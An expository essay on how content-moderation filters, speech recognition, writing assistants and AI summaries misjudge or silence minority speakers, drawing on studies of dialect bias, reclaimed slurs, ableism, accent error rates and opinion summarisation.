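African American English is the best-documented case of a dialect that raises a filter's score. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that filters of the time were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in this dialect. They traced the problem to two collections of labelled tweets commonly used for training, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. In both, tweets whose vocabulary suggested African American English were more likely to be labelled with terms such as "offensive" or "abusive".

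Sap and colleagues then trained a filter on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White Americans. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. When labellers had objected to a tweet, both filters were more likely to pass it as harmless if it was in White-aligned English.

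A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. The first filter correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others. This is probably because labellers had marked most of the tweets in the dialect as offensive, so a filter that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the labels. The false positive rates may also be too low, because removing a harmless greeting counts as correct if a labeller marked it as offensive.

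Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had the same problem. It rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% likely to be toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. The second sentence uses an ordinary construction in African American English.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labellers would judge tweets differently when prompted to consider dialect or race. They showed 1,351 tweets to online workers. Without information about dialect, the workers said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged workers to think about the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can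 also encourage labellers' biases.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained filters on five collections of tweets and found the same bias each time. Later work on the labellers, as summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that those with stronger racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher towards African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) adds that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these labellers' ratings.

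Researchers have tried several fixes. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes adversarial training, in which a model learns to recognise abuse while a second component pushes it to discard the signs of dialect. Another team tried to correct the labels by using the language model GPT-3 to convert tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. This can keep a harmless greeting from being labelled abusive, but it makes White-aligned English the standard for judging African American English.

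Newer filters cover many languages, but a large part of the problem now is that they work much better in some than in others. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested how well five open systems ranked hateful posts above similar harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters. If a report includes only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a filter that flags almost nothing rarely flags harmless posts.

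### One filter and two groups

An invented example shows how these rates turn into removals. Group A writes 10,000 posts and group B writes 1,000. In both groups, 2% of posts break the rules, and the filter flags 80% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's acceptable posts and 10% of B's, and the platform removes every flagged post.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 200 | 20 |
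| Correct removals | 160 | 16 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,800 | 980 |
| Wrongful removals | 490 | 98 |
| All removals | 650 | 114 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 25% | 14% |

Most removals are mistakes in both groups, although a false positive rate of 5% sounds low. Acceptable posts are so numerous that a small share of them exceeds a large share of the abusive ones. In general,

share of removals that are correct = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

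where p is the share of posts that break the rules, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. If a fifth of posts broke the rules instead of a fiftieth, the same filter would be right about 80% of its removals in group A and 67% in group B. Test sets that are half abusive, as Hartmann and colleagues' were, therefore make a filter's removals look far more reliable than they would be on a mostly civil forum.

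Group B writes 9% of the posts but has 17% of the wrongful removals, and its members are twice as likely as group A's to lose an acceptable post. The platform could easily overlook this. Five out of six wrongful removals affect group A because A writes more, and the overall false positive rate is about 5.5%, close to A's rate.

Suppose the platform raises the threshold, which halves both false positive rates but lowers the share of abuse it catches from 80% to 60%. Wrongful removals fall to 245 for group A and 49 for group B. B's rate is still twice A's, and the number of rule-breaking posts that stay up doubles from 44 to 88. If half of A's rule-breaking posts are attacks on members of B, then B keeps 49 more of its posts but faces 40 such attacks instead of 20. That may leave B better off if the attacks are mild insults, but worse off if they are threats.

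Raising the threshold for group B alone could make the false positive rates equal. But the platform would have to know or guess who belongs to B, and some of the abuse that B's members receive comes from other members. Sabadin and colleagues point out that lowering a filter's sensitivity to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the filter must get better at telling abusive posts from acceptable ones. A common measure of this ability is how often the filter scores a random abusive post higher than a random acceptable one; guessing would achieve 50%. On a large set of online comments, Hartmann and colleagues reported 97% for Perspective and 67% for Google's service. At the settings they tested, Google's service missed only 1.8% of the abuse but flagged 58.4% of the acceptable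 comments. A different threshold would have reduced those false positives, but the service would then have missed much more abuse.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that some members of the group it targets use among themselves with pride or affection. Any filter that depends on vocabulary will have difficulty classifying these words, because a slur is often the strongest sign of abuse but may be friendly when group members use it with each other.

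HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" alongside hateful uses of the same word. The four systems in the original test correctly classified only about 18–40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They were almost perfect on harmless swearing, such as swearing in praise of a good idea. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. They also cite a 2021 analysis in which a toxicity service gave many prominent drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often insult each other to practise for hostility from outside.

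*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked people from communities that have reclaimed slurs which uses they consider acceptable. The study collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur that the paper calls the f-word, and the b-word for women. Twenty-one annotators from these communities judged whether each use was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if its author belonged to the community, and if its author did not.

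The annotators rarely agreed. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. Alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and researchers usually want about 0.80. Agreement was somewhat higher on whether a use was derogatory, but never above 0.33. For example, one annotator took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

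Part of the disagreement came from missing context, since the annotators, like most filters, saw only the text. But interviews with seven of them suggested that it also came from their upbringing and their own experiences with the words. Most annotators joined through networks for people who work in AI, so they do not represent their communities. This doesn't weaken the main finding much, because a more varied group would probably have disagreed at least as often. Because community members disagree, hiring them as labellers will not produce one correct answer, and a developer who keeps only the majority's answer discards real differences in how they judge the words.

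Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' wishes with Perspective's scores by calculating the average gap:

average gap = (1/n) × Σ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the share of annotators who wanted post i reported, sᵢ is Perspective's identity-attack score for that post, and n is the number of posts. A smaller gap means Perspective's scores match the annotators' judgments more closely.

| Word | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
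|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were consistent with assuming that the author is not Black. None of the 100 posts with that word scored below 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. For the f-word slur, the scores fit poorly whether or not the author was assumed to belong to the group it targets. One of the worst mismatches was a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used the word in its ordinary British sense of "cigarette".

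### Written policies and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help customers move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Researchers also used it as a standard measure of toxicity, even though Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without notice, which changed their results.

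Many platforms are replacing these filters with language models that follow a written policy. In principle this suits reclaimed slurs, because a policy can state that friendly uses are acceptable. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this approach with eight language-model systems on the same 300 posts, using Perspective for comparison. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). All eight are now old, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

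They compared each system's verdicts with the annotators' majority vote, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is how often the system and the majority agree, and e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa across the three words ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. Building a system specifically for moderation made no consistent difference. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one.

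WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so this task was outside its intended use. LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. Many reclaimed uses are acceptable under that definition, but the system often flagged them as hate, so unclear rules don't fully explain the failure.

The very low scores for the n-word are hard to interpret. When Chance and colleagues treated all kinds of reclamation as one category, the annotators' agreement about this word was −0.025, slightly worse than chance. With so little agreement, a majority vote is close to random, so even an excellent system might score near zero against it. Perspective's high scores for posts with the n-word are better evidence of a problem for Black users, because they do not depend on how the annotators classified reclamation.

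The systems were also at a disadvantage because annotators judged reclamation on the assumption that the author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt did not ask the models to assume this. A second prompt did, and it also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Chance and Chang attribute the resulting changes to the definitions, but some may come from the assumption about the author.

The second prompt changed the models' explanations more than their judgements. Its definition of reclaimed use mentioned "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and the models often repeated these words in their explanations. They had previously written about affectionate language for the b-word and LGBTQ identity for the f-word, but now they gave much the same reasons for all three words. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of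 the n-word was *derogatory*.

A likely reason is that a definition doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it. To apply "camaraderie", the model needs to know whether the writer and the reader are friends, which a single post may not reveal. Even without knowing this, the model can write a sentence about camaraderie to support either verdict. The annotators' disagreements suggest that a human moderator with the same definition and post would have a similar problem.

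The verdicts did improve for some models, at least on Chance and Chang's measure, F1. It combines the share of reclaimed uses that a model recognises with the share of its "reclaimed" verdicts that are correct. F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after its policy was changed to state that reclaimed language is not a violation.

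But a model can raise its F1 here by answering "reclaimed" more often. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always giving that answer would score 0.74. ShieldGemma's estimates of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change may partly reflect better judgement, but because it lowered the estimates for both kinds of post, it also worked like a higher threshold and would let more real abuse through.

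WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 could not be adjusted by prompt in this test. A platform that discovers a fault in a system like these has to retrain it, replace it or have people moderate the affected posts. Chance and Chang favour human review for language whose meaning depends on the speaker, and they want the communities concerned to help set the rules.

### Posts about racism

People who describe an experience of racism often have to repeat what someone called them or mention their own race, and many are angry. A filter that works from vocabulary can therefore misclassify their posts as abuse. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) note that writing about such experiences on social media offers distinctive benefits to the people who had them, so removing one of these posts can harm its writer more than removing an opinion would.

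In tests on real posts from a neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post of this kind removed had a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. A count of wrongful removals would therefore leave out some of the harm, because removals can also hurt people whose own posts stayed up.

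Human moderators can make the same mistake. BuzzFeed News reported that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor suspended Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, for 48 hours during a period of racial-justice protests. She had mocked neighbours she considered racist, telling them "We SEE you", and volunteer moderators flagged the comment as uncivil. The comment was rude, so a moderator who applied the civility rule evenly might also have flagged it. It is harder to tell whether the moderators were as strict about the posts she was answering. Seymour, a former volunteer moderator, said that people of colour get reported a lot.

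A filter that learns from users' reports will tend to flag what those users report. Sending borderline posts to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers judge them better than the users did. That may be achievable, since the researchers who studied the neighbourhood posts found that rewording the community's guidelines reduced this kind of flagging among people of all political leanings. An appeal could also restore a wrongly removed post, though perhaps only after the conversation has moved on.

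### Abuse that filters miss

The same reliance on vocabulary lets through abuse that contains no obvious insults. One test sentence in Hartmann and colleagues' audit links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without mentioning race or using a slur. On the collection that includes this sentence, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. All five services did poorly on indirect hate, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people.

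Disabled people receive a lot of abuse of this kind, some of it phrased as praise. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments and classified 175 as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 as not. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, three toxicity filters and four language models rate the comments. The people and the language models used a ten-point scale.

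| Rater | Average toxicity of ableist comments |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 |
| OpenAI's filter | 4.03 |
| Microsoft's filter | 3.39 |
| Perspective | 3.34 |

Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, so a low score does not mean quite the same thing as a low rating from a person. Comparing how the filters and disabled people ranked the comments is more informative. Their rankings were only loosely similar, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The language models did no better on this measure, even though their average scores were closer to disabled people's.

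Some of the largest gaps between disabled people's ratings and the models' were for compliments. Disabled people rated a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. They rated a remark praising a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see" 8.40, and Gemini rated it 2.60. These are positive stereotypes, which a model that mainly detects hostility is likely to score low.

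The models also made the opposite mistake. One comment explained, in capital letters, that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A filter built on the models' ratings could remove a complaint about a slur and leave the backhanded compliment in place. The study cannot show how often this happens now, because the models are old and it included only 25 non-ableist comments.

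Several disabled participants wanted an explanation that would teach the writer something, and one described the models' explanations as "condemnation with no explanation". The participants had not asked for every comment they rated as highly toxic to be deleted. *Women’s Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces* argues more generally that a narrow focus on detecting and deleting posts often harms the communities it should protect.

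Platforms can cause serious harm when they miss abuse in a language they serve badly, and an argument that considers only false positives would overlook the people harmed. According to an Amnesty International report cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Meta's systems failed to respond adequately to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms promoted that content.

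### Removing less

Platforms could wrongly remove fewer posts by minorities if they moderated less, but members of minorities also receive much of the abuse that looser moderation lets through. Some respond by leaving the discussion, as Goldberg and colleagues note, so too little moderation can silence them too. There is also evidence that removal works. *X under Musk’s leadership* reviews research in which hate speech on Reddit as a whole decreased after the site banned hateful communities, and followers of banned users on X posted less toxic content afterwards.

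Defenders of free expression reply that the rules are vague and that whoever enforces them will often misjudge unpopular or unfamiliar speakers. They add that a deleted post is a definite loss to its writer, whereas readers who dislike a post can mute its writer or answer back. The findings on dialect, reclaimed slurs and posts about racism support their first point. Hartmann and colleagues also found that filters tend to flag counter-speech, the replies that challenge hate, so strict filtering can weaken the remedy these defenders prefer.

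The second part is weaker. Muting one person does little when fifty are harassing someone, and it doesn't stop other people from reading a false accusation. People who have to answer hostile messages every day also carry a burden that other members do not. The reply is therefore most convincing about jokes, dialect and disputed words, and least convincing about threats and coordinated harassment.

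Platforms can apply different levels of strictness to different kinds of posts. They can remove explicit threats automatically and have people who know the community review posts containing words with several meanings. They can also ask a writer to reconsider before posting, or limit how many people see a doubtful post. Showing a post to fewer people is a milder penalty than deleting it, but it is harder for the writer to notice, so it needs the same checks for differences between groups.

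### What large platforms changed after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced looser moderation. Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and would act on lesser ones mainly after a user reported them. It would also raise the confidence threshold for removing a post. Meta had been removing millions of items a day the previous month, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, which would be hundreds of thousands a day.

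Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement. Its hateful conduct policy now allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Unlike raising a threshold, this makes acceptable what used to be a violation, so even a perfectly accurate filter would leave such posts up, and Meta would not count them as missed abuse in its statistics. In early 2025, YouTube removed "gender identity and expression" from the list of protected characteristics in its hate speech policy, but it described this as an edit to the text and said that enforcement had not changed.

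Relying on users' reports also burdens minorities, because the targets of abuse have to read it, report it and wait. In one survey of young people from racial minorities, 79% had reported racist abuse to platforms and got no answer or an unsatisfactory one, while only 6% had reported it and been satisfied. Users can also report the wrong posts, as they did in the neighbourhood network.

Meta later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment made up slightly more of what people saw on Facebook. One would expect both changes from a higher threshold, though the narrower rules also affect what counts as a mistake. The figures do not separate users by race, dialect or disability, so they don't show whether Black users got more of their harmless posts back, or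 whether gay and transgender users now see more abuse than before. Meta more recently announced a plan to hand more enforcement to AI, which it says makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but that figure is also an average and has the same limitation.

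## Assistants that mishear, rewrite or summarise people

A platform's moderation statistics count the posts it removes. An assistant can also silence someone by garbling their warning in a caption, softening it with a tone checker or leaving it out of a summary, but those statistics would not include such changes. How much harm a change does depends partly on whether the speaker chose it, can see it and can undo it.

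### Speech that software gets wrong

Captions, meeting transcripts and voice assistants all rely on speech recognition, software that turns audio into text. Researchers usually measure its mistakes by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person spoke, S is the number the software replaced, D is the number it dropped, and I is the number it added. Suppose someone on Mara's team says "this will lose customer records" and the caption reads "this will use customer records". The error rate is 1/5, or 20%. It would also be 20% if the software had only added "the" before "customer", a harmless error. Mara relies on the captions, so she would have no reason to suspect that her colleague had just agreed with her.

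*TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in Caribbean English, reports that a 2020 test of five commercial systems found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Newer systems make far fewer errors, but their error rates still differ between groups. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of sentences, so vocabulary could not explain the differences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had almost equal rates, 10.3% and 9.4%, but it was less accurate for Black speakers than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, so the ratio between groups means little without the rates themselves.

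Some newer assistants answer spoken questions directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports an audit of two of them, and the table gives the share of questions they got wrong.

| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Spanish | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Mandarin | 11.9% | 10.2% |

Some of these wrong answers have nothing to do with hearing, since the models also answered some questions wrongly when the speaker had an American accent. But speakers with a Mandarin accent got nearly twice as many wrong answers.

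The largest gaps affect people with dysarthria, a loss of muscle control in speech that can result from cerebral palsy, a stroke or Parkinson's disease. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The best had error rates of about 1 to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. These rates are rough because the study had only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria, but they suggest that voice control fails some of the people who most need it. Many people with motor impairments have no other practical way to use a computer.

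### Why better systems have not closed the gap

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with whichever other accent had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the sets. In one of those two, which compares southern British with Irish speakers, the gap widened again with the most recent releases.

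They also found large steps backwards, the worst of them a rise of 65 points for one accent from one system to the next. That figure needs some caution because the next system was Meta's MMS, which was built to cover as many languages as possible, and nobody had to replace an older system with it. It may matter more that only 12 of the 61 evaluations reported by the systems' developers took any account of accent diversity, because developers who don't test an accent won't notice when a new version handles it worse.

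*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined how speech recognition models handle two regular features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and they may shorten a consonant cluster at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening a cluster mostly affected recognition of that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors that either feature caused.

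Training a system on the kind of speech it mishears can greatly reduce its errors. *TRIDENT* cites work on Jamaican Patois in which a large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%. A smaller version, trained further on Patois from a collection of about 43 hours, had an error rate of 30%. That is still too high for reliable captions, but the improvement suggests that much of the gap in accuracy comes from what developers choose to collect.

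### Fluent mistakes

Older speech recognition software tended to produce nonsense when it failed, so readers could see the error. Systems such as Whisper generate text word by word, much as a language model does, so they can fill a gap with a plausible sentence. In one of Ginjala and colleagues' examples, a speaker with an Indian accent read aloud "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper-large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

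That model had a higher error rate on Indian accents (19.0%) than the much smaller Whisper-small (17.6%) because it added so many words. Most of the additions were loops or small grammatical words, but about 9% changed the meaning. The five models that pass audio to a full language model added far fewer words, so the problem is avoidable. Pauses could also cause it. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's errors for African accents rose fourfold, while those for Canadian accents barely changed. Meetings contain many pauses, and people speaking a second language may need to pause more.

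Transcription software can tidy up people's speech as well as mishear it. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) includes a non-native speaker's story about two people who swap suitcases by accident. The speaker said that they "picked the wrong suitcase". A commercial service removed several hesitations and repetitions, but it also dropped the word "wrong", which is the point of the story.

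### What mishearing does to the speaker

In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether viewers hold subtitle errors against the speaker. They showed 207 people in the United States one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men, and used an AI voice service to give the same man either an American or an Indian accent. Each viewer saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with real errors from Google Meet. Google Meet's average error rate on these clips was 31%, the highest of the seven services compared.

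Subtitle errors lowered ratings of the speaker by about half a point on a five-point scale, from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American accent. Viewers also thought the speaker less knowledgeable, although they could hear what he said. The drop in ratings was similar for both accents, but people whose accents produce more errors would be marked down more often. The experiment compared very bad subtitles with perfect ones, so it doesn't show whether the difference between error rates of 3% and 8% matters to viewers. The accents were also fairly similar in a pre-test, so this is a weak test of whether viewers are harsher on an accent they look down on.

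For harms outside the laboratory, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, interviewed 16 multicultural users of voice assistants in Pittsburgh. They describe six kinds of harm:

- *Conflict with other people.* One man's assistant entered meetings wrongly in his calendar, and his colleagues blamed him for missing them.
- *A less useful product at the same price.* The same man went back to a paper diary.
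- *Extra work.* Users repeated themselves, or put on another accent to get a response.
- *Harm to identity.* One woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names before the assistant would call them.
- *Physical danger.* A driver got lost while her navigation app failed to understand her.
- *Distress.* Users described frustration and feeling alienated.

The researchers recruited only people with bad experiences, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. In one story, a grandmother's phone kept calling the wrong people. Everyone could see the mistake but not its cause, and her family blamed her rather than the software, pressing her to speak properly. When they visited, they found that she had been giving the right commands all along.

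Many people do not choose the software that transcribes their speech, because an employer or the host of a call selects it. Speakers can rarely check their own captions while talking. They may be able to correct a transcript afterwards, but colleagues may already have acted on it. Some tools aim to let people correct errors sooner. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that briefly summarises what each person has said during the meeting, so that participants can point out remarks credited to the wrong speaker. It would not undo the consequences of earlier errors, such as missed meetings or phone calls in the middle of the night.

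### Suggestions that change how people write

A writing assistant seems to give its users more control, because they can refuse each change. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey after the writer's own words, and the writer could press Tab to accept them.

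| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the finished text from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted in a typical text | 25% | 19% |

Both groups wrote faster with AI, but the Indian writers accepted more suggestions, changed them more often, and gained less speed from each one. The model's first suggestions show why, since they were always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. No Indian writer wrote about the public figure the model suggested first.

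Indian and American texts also became more alike with AI. The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and scored how similar the lists were on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between the two countries' texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from these lists was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the roughly 55% it would have got by always guessing the larger group.

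The AI did more than correct the Indian writers' grammar. According to a grammar checker, errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the fall among Indian writers could have been due to chance. The content also changed. An essay on the festival of Diwali written without AI mentioned worship of the goddess Laxmi, while one written with it described sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

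The evidence that Indians came to write like Americans, rather than everyone coming to write like GPT-4o, is weaker. Similarity also rose within each country, as it would if all the writers were borrowing from the same source. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared writers who had AI in one country with writers who did not in the other. Indian texts written with AI moved towards American texts written without it more than American texts with AI moved towards Indian texts without it, but both shifts were small. The tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results look more certain than they are. Few people changed their subject. Three Indian writers with AI chose sushi, compared with none without it, and the share choosing Christmas barely changed.

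The writers chose each suggestion, saw it and could delete it, but they had no way of noticing the overall drift because they couldn't see what they would have written alone. People also accept suggestions one at a time, without being asked whether they want to sound more American. Chrome and Edge now switch autocompletion on by default, so people may not even have chosen to use it.

### Tone correction and being taken seriously

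A tone checker makes larger changes at once. The softened version of Mara's warning about the customer records is more polite, but it makes a weaker claim, and a manager could reasonably ignore it. If the assistant shows her both versions before she sends the message, she can keep the warning and soften the greeting. If it rewrites her messages after she sends them, she may learn of the change only when nobody responds.

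Many people already switch between accents or varieties of a language to suit their listeners, which linguists call code-switching. Wenzel and Kaufman's interviewees did it to suit a machine. Software that converts a message into the standard variety would save people that work. Defenders of such tools can also argue that second-language speakers are already at a disadvantage. In *LINC* (2025), researchers who speak English as a second language described struggling to keep up in meetings and to find the right words in time. Kadoma and colleagues review research which found that listeners consider people with non-standard accents less credible. On this view, people whose English makes readers doubt their competence are already silenced, and rewriting their messages lets them be heard.

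This is a good argument for offering the tools, which also saved the Indian writers more than a minute and a half per text. But it doesn't justify every change the tools make. Removing the goddess from a writer's account of Diwali, for example, doesn't make her more likely to get two weeks' leave. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to read the texts, so their experiment cannot show whether the AI made Indian writers more persuasive. And if the tools do help by hiding a writer's background, her readers never get used to other kinds of English, which makes things harder for people who write without help or have to speak. That harm matters, but it would be unfair to make one job applicant responsible for preventing it by sending a letter she thinks will fail. The decision should be hers, so the assistant has to ask her whether she wants the changes and keep her original.

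### Correcting ableist language

Some writing tools change other people's words on behalf of a minority. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) tested how disabled people judge such corrections. They had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters and chose ones that disabled readers found subtly prejudiced. They asked 110 disabled people to mark the ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest better wording. Another group of more than 100 disabled people compared these annotations with GPT-4o's own.

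Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's set of annotations, 23.4% preferred the human set and 32.7% had no preference. Participants rated the two sets of explanations almost identically, so this result doesn't show that disabled people like AI explanations better than human ones. Participants also agreed equally with both sets' corrections and choices of phrases. They liked the AI's set for its clear and consistent presentation.

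The human set was at a disadvantage in that comparison. It combined many people's comments, which GPT-4o had condensed and the researchers had edited to restore the original wording. Participants complained that its corrections didn't always match its explanations, as might be expected of a text with many authors. Participants were also told at first that both sets came from AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o compares with one thoughtful disabled editor.

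Participants' criticisms of the AI are more relevant to silencing. One Deaf reader said removing a mention of deafness had made the character's portrayal poorer. Others thought the AI smoothed over struggles that the story ought to show, and one objected to forcing everybody to use one set of acceptable words. A machine had written these stories about invented people. Someone who has written about her own deafness could lose more from the same correction, and a tool that made it without asking would be changing the words of a person it was supposed to protect.

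### Summaries and minority opinions

Public consultations produce more text than officials can read. Goldberg and colleagues describe systems such as Polis, where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and displays statements typical of each group, so a minority can appear as its own group, in its members' words. But fully analysing one of these dialogues typically takes dozens of hours of skilled work, so officials might give the task to a language model.

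*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent people with unusual opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two subjects, tariffs and how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they thought they held a minority view. Several models then summarised each set of 1,000 opinions. On average, every model's summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than they represented everyone else.

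Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because a short summary has to leave something out, and giving more space to common opinions is not obviously unfair. Voting theorists have tried to define how much a minority can demand. Under one rule, called justified representation, if n people choose k statements to represent them, any group of n/k people who support the same statement must include at least one person who supports something on the final list. With 1,000 people and ten statements, a group needs 100 members to be guaranteed this, so 60 wheelchair users who object to a new bus route would have no guarantee. They would have one with twenty statements, because the threshold falls to 50. Choosing the length of a summary may look like a purely editorial decision, but it can determine which minorities have a claim to be represented.

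*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for selecting participants' statements as an alternative to AI summaries. One rule, balanced justified representation, requires each selected statement to represent about the same number of people, so a few popular statements cannot satisfy it. It can still select two statements that make the same point, which wastes space. Whichever rule is used, selection keeps the participants' own wording, so their meaning cannot shift in a paraphrase and each participant can check whether her statement is on the list.

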